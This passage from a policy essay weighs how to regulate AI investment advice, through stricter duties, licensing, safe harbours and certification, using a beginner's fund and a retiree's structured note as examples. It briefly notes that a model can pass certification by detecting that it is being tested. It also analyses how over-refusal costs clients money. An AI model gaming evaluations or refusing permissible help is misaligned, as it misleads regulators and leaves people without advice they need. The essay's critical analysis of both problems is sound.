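The more serious objection is that stricter duties for AI could keep clients with worse human advisers. Feng and colleagues describe human advice as vulnerable to sales pressure, commissions and a preference for in-house products, and the Canadian records show that advisers often tailored portfolios very little. If a rule delayed a good AI adviser for five years, it would prevent the AI's mistakes, but those clients would remain exposed to mistakes by human advisers. Such a rule is easier to defend for the note than for the beginner's fund, because a mistake with the note could cost the retiree tens of thousands.

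Firms may also be unable to comply alone. Many told Mills that they expect to remain responsible for outcomes even though they have little insight into, or control over, their suppliers' models. Strict duties would give brokerages a reason to demand better information from developers, but a small brokerage has little bargaining power over a company like OpenAI. Unless developers had some duties too, the rule might mostly favour large banks that can negotiate better terms or build their own systems.

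### Licensing the model, or rewarding a pass

Under suitability rules, recommendations are judged individually, often after the client has lost money. An AI model is also a product, so an official or independent examiner could test it before anyone relies on it. Under a licensing regime, a model would need approval before it could recommend investments. Under a safe harbour, testing would be voluntary, but a provider whose system passed would gain some protection from penalties or lawsuits. Either approach would give providers more certainty than a duty to act reasonably.

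Since 2006, American pension law has let financial advisers use a computer model to advise members of workplace retirement plans, even when a conflict of interest would otherwise bar them from giving advice. An independent expert must first certify the model. It must apply generally accepted investment theories, use relevant facts about the saver, and not favour the adviser's own products. A material change to the model requires a new certificate, and an independent auditor must review the arrangement every year.

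Congress designed this exemption for systems that choose among a plan's fixed list of investments. A language model can discuss any product and may change several times a year, so applying the same process to one would be slower and less conclusive. But the exemption shows that lawmakers can set conditions for a computer's advice without deciding whether the computer understands anything.

The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, a newer American proposal introduced in 2025, is closer to a safe harbour. It would let regulated firms run AI test projects under alternative compliance plans approved by their regulators. This would help brokerages experiment but do little for the developer of a general-purpose assistant that no financial regulator supervises.

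In Britain, Mills wants the FCA's AI Lab to assess models used in finance and share what it learns "without becoming a certification function", which stops short of licensing. The Investment Association, which represents fund managers, supports expanding the lab. For agents that act for consumers, Mills recommends common standards on who an agent represents, what it may do and how the consumer can withdraw permission. These standards would help prevent an agent from buying the note without the retiree's authority, but they would not help prevent bad advice to buy it.

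Mills also mentions the Designated Activities Regime, which could cover general-purpose assistants. It lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring everyone who does it to become a fully authorised firm. The Treasury might, for instance, designate the recommendation of named investments by widely used AI systems. The FCA could then require developers to test for unsuitable answers and report serious failures, without treating them as financial advisers. Mills does not propose this rule, but it would fit his suggestion of graduated intervention aimed at specific activities.

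The main danger of any certificate is that people will trust it too much. A model can pass a test because it detects that it is being tested, and a later update can make the result out of date. A safe harbour also raises a question of fairness. If a certified system gives the retiree bad advice and the certificate protects the firm from his claim, he bears the loss so that the firm can be certain about its liability.

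A narrower safe harbour would protect a firm from fines but not from having to compensate clients, and would lapse if the model changed or the firm stopped monitoring it. This design is much better, although it gives firms less reason to take part. It would also work better for the beginner than for the retiree. An examiner could test advice on a few dozen broad funds quite thoroughly, but every structured note has its own terms, so a certificate issued in January is little evidence of how well the model would advise on a note designed in June. Certification is therefore most practical for broad funds, which need it least but are also what most beginners should be buying.

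### What each standard would require

For the two clients, the proposals would work out roughly as follows:

| Standard | Broker's AI and the beginner's fund | Broker's AI and the retiree's note | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | Ask about debts, savings and time horizon, and consider cheaper alternatives | Know the note's terms and the issuer's risk, and refuse if the note does not fit | Meet the same duties for both products, or only explain them |
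| Duties graded by product | Ask a few screening questions, then suggest a suitable broad fund | Meet the full duties | Name broad funds after screening, but only explain the note unless it meets the full duties |
| Stricter duties | Test at scale, monitor live advice and be able to stop it quickly | Test on this particular note, with a person approving each recommendation | Recommend nothing until the developer has done equivalent testing |
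| Licence or safe harbour | Recommend freely within the tested list of funds | Pass a separate test for this note | Seek approval for simple funds, with the note probably outside it |

Refusing to answer is often the cheapest way for a provider to comply with any of these standards, so the client's loss from a refusal matters. If the beginner gets no help and leaves her 5,000 at 1 percent for 30 years, she will have about 6,700. At 5 percent, she would have about 21,600. Stock returns are uncertain, but over 30 years her expected loss from a refusal is large compared with her initial 5,000.

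An assistant can avoid most of that cost without naming a fund. It can explain what a broad index fund is, why fees matter, and why she should pay off expensive debts first. That might be enough for a confident beginner to choose for herself. A less confident beginner may give up without a specific recommendation, or ask a stranger on social media for one.

Refusing to recommend the note costs the retiree much less. Over five years, 100,000 in the note would pay 35,000 in interest and his savings account would pay 20,000, ignoring interest on the interest. If the index stays above the barrier, not buying costs him 15,000. If the index ends at 50, the note repays only half his 100,000, and not buying leaves him 35,000 better off.

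A refusal to discuss the note at all is more harmful, because he may be left with only the bank's brochure. The most useful answer might be that he could lose half of his 100,000 and probably should not buy. But advice against buying can also count as investment advice in both countries, so a developer wanting to avoid the duties would have reason to block that answer too. Regulators could reduce this problem with a narrow exception for explaining how a client might lose money on a product that someone else has offered him. It would let the assistant show the retiree what happens if the index ends at 50, but not recommend a different note.
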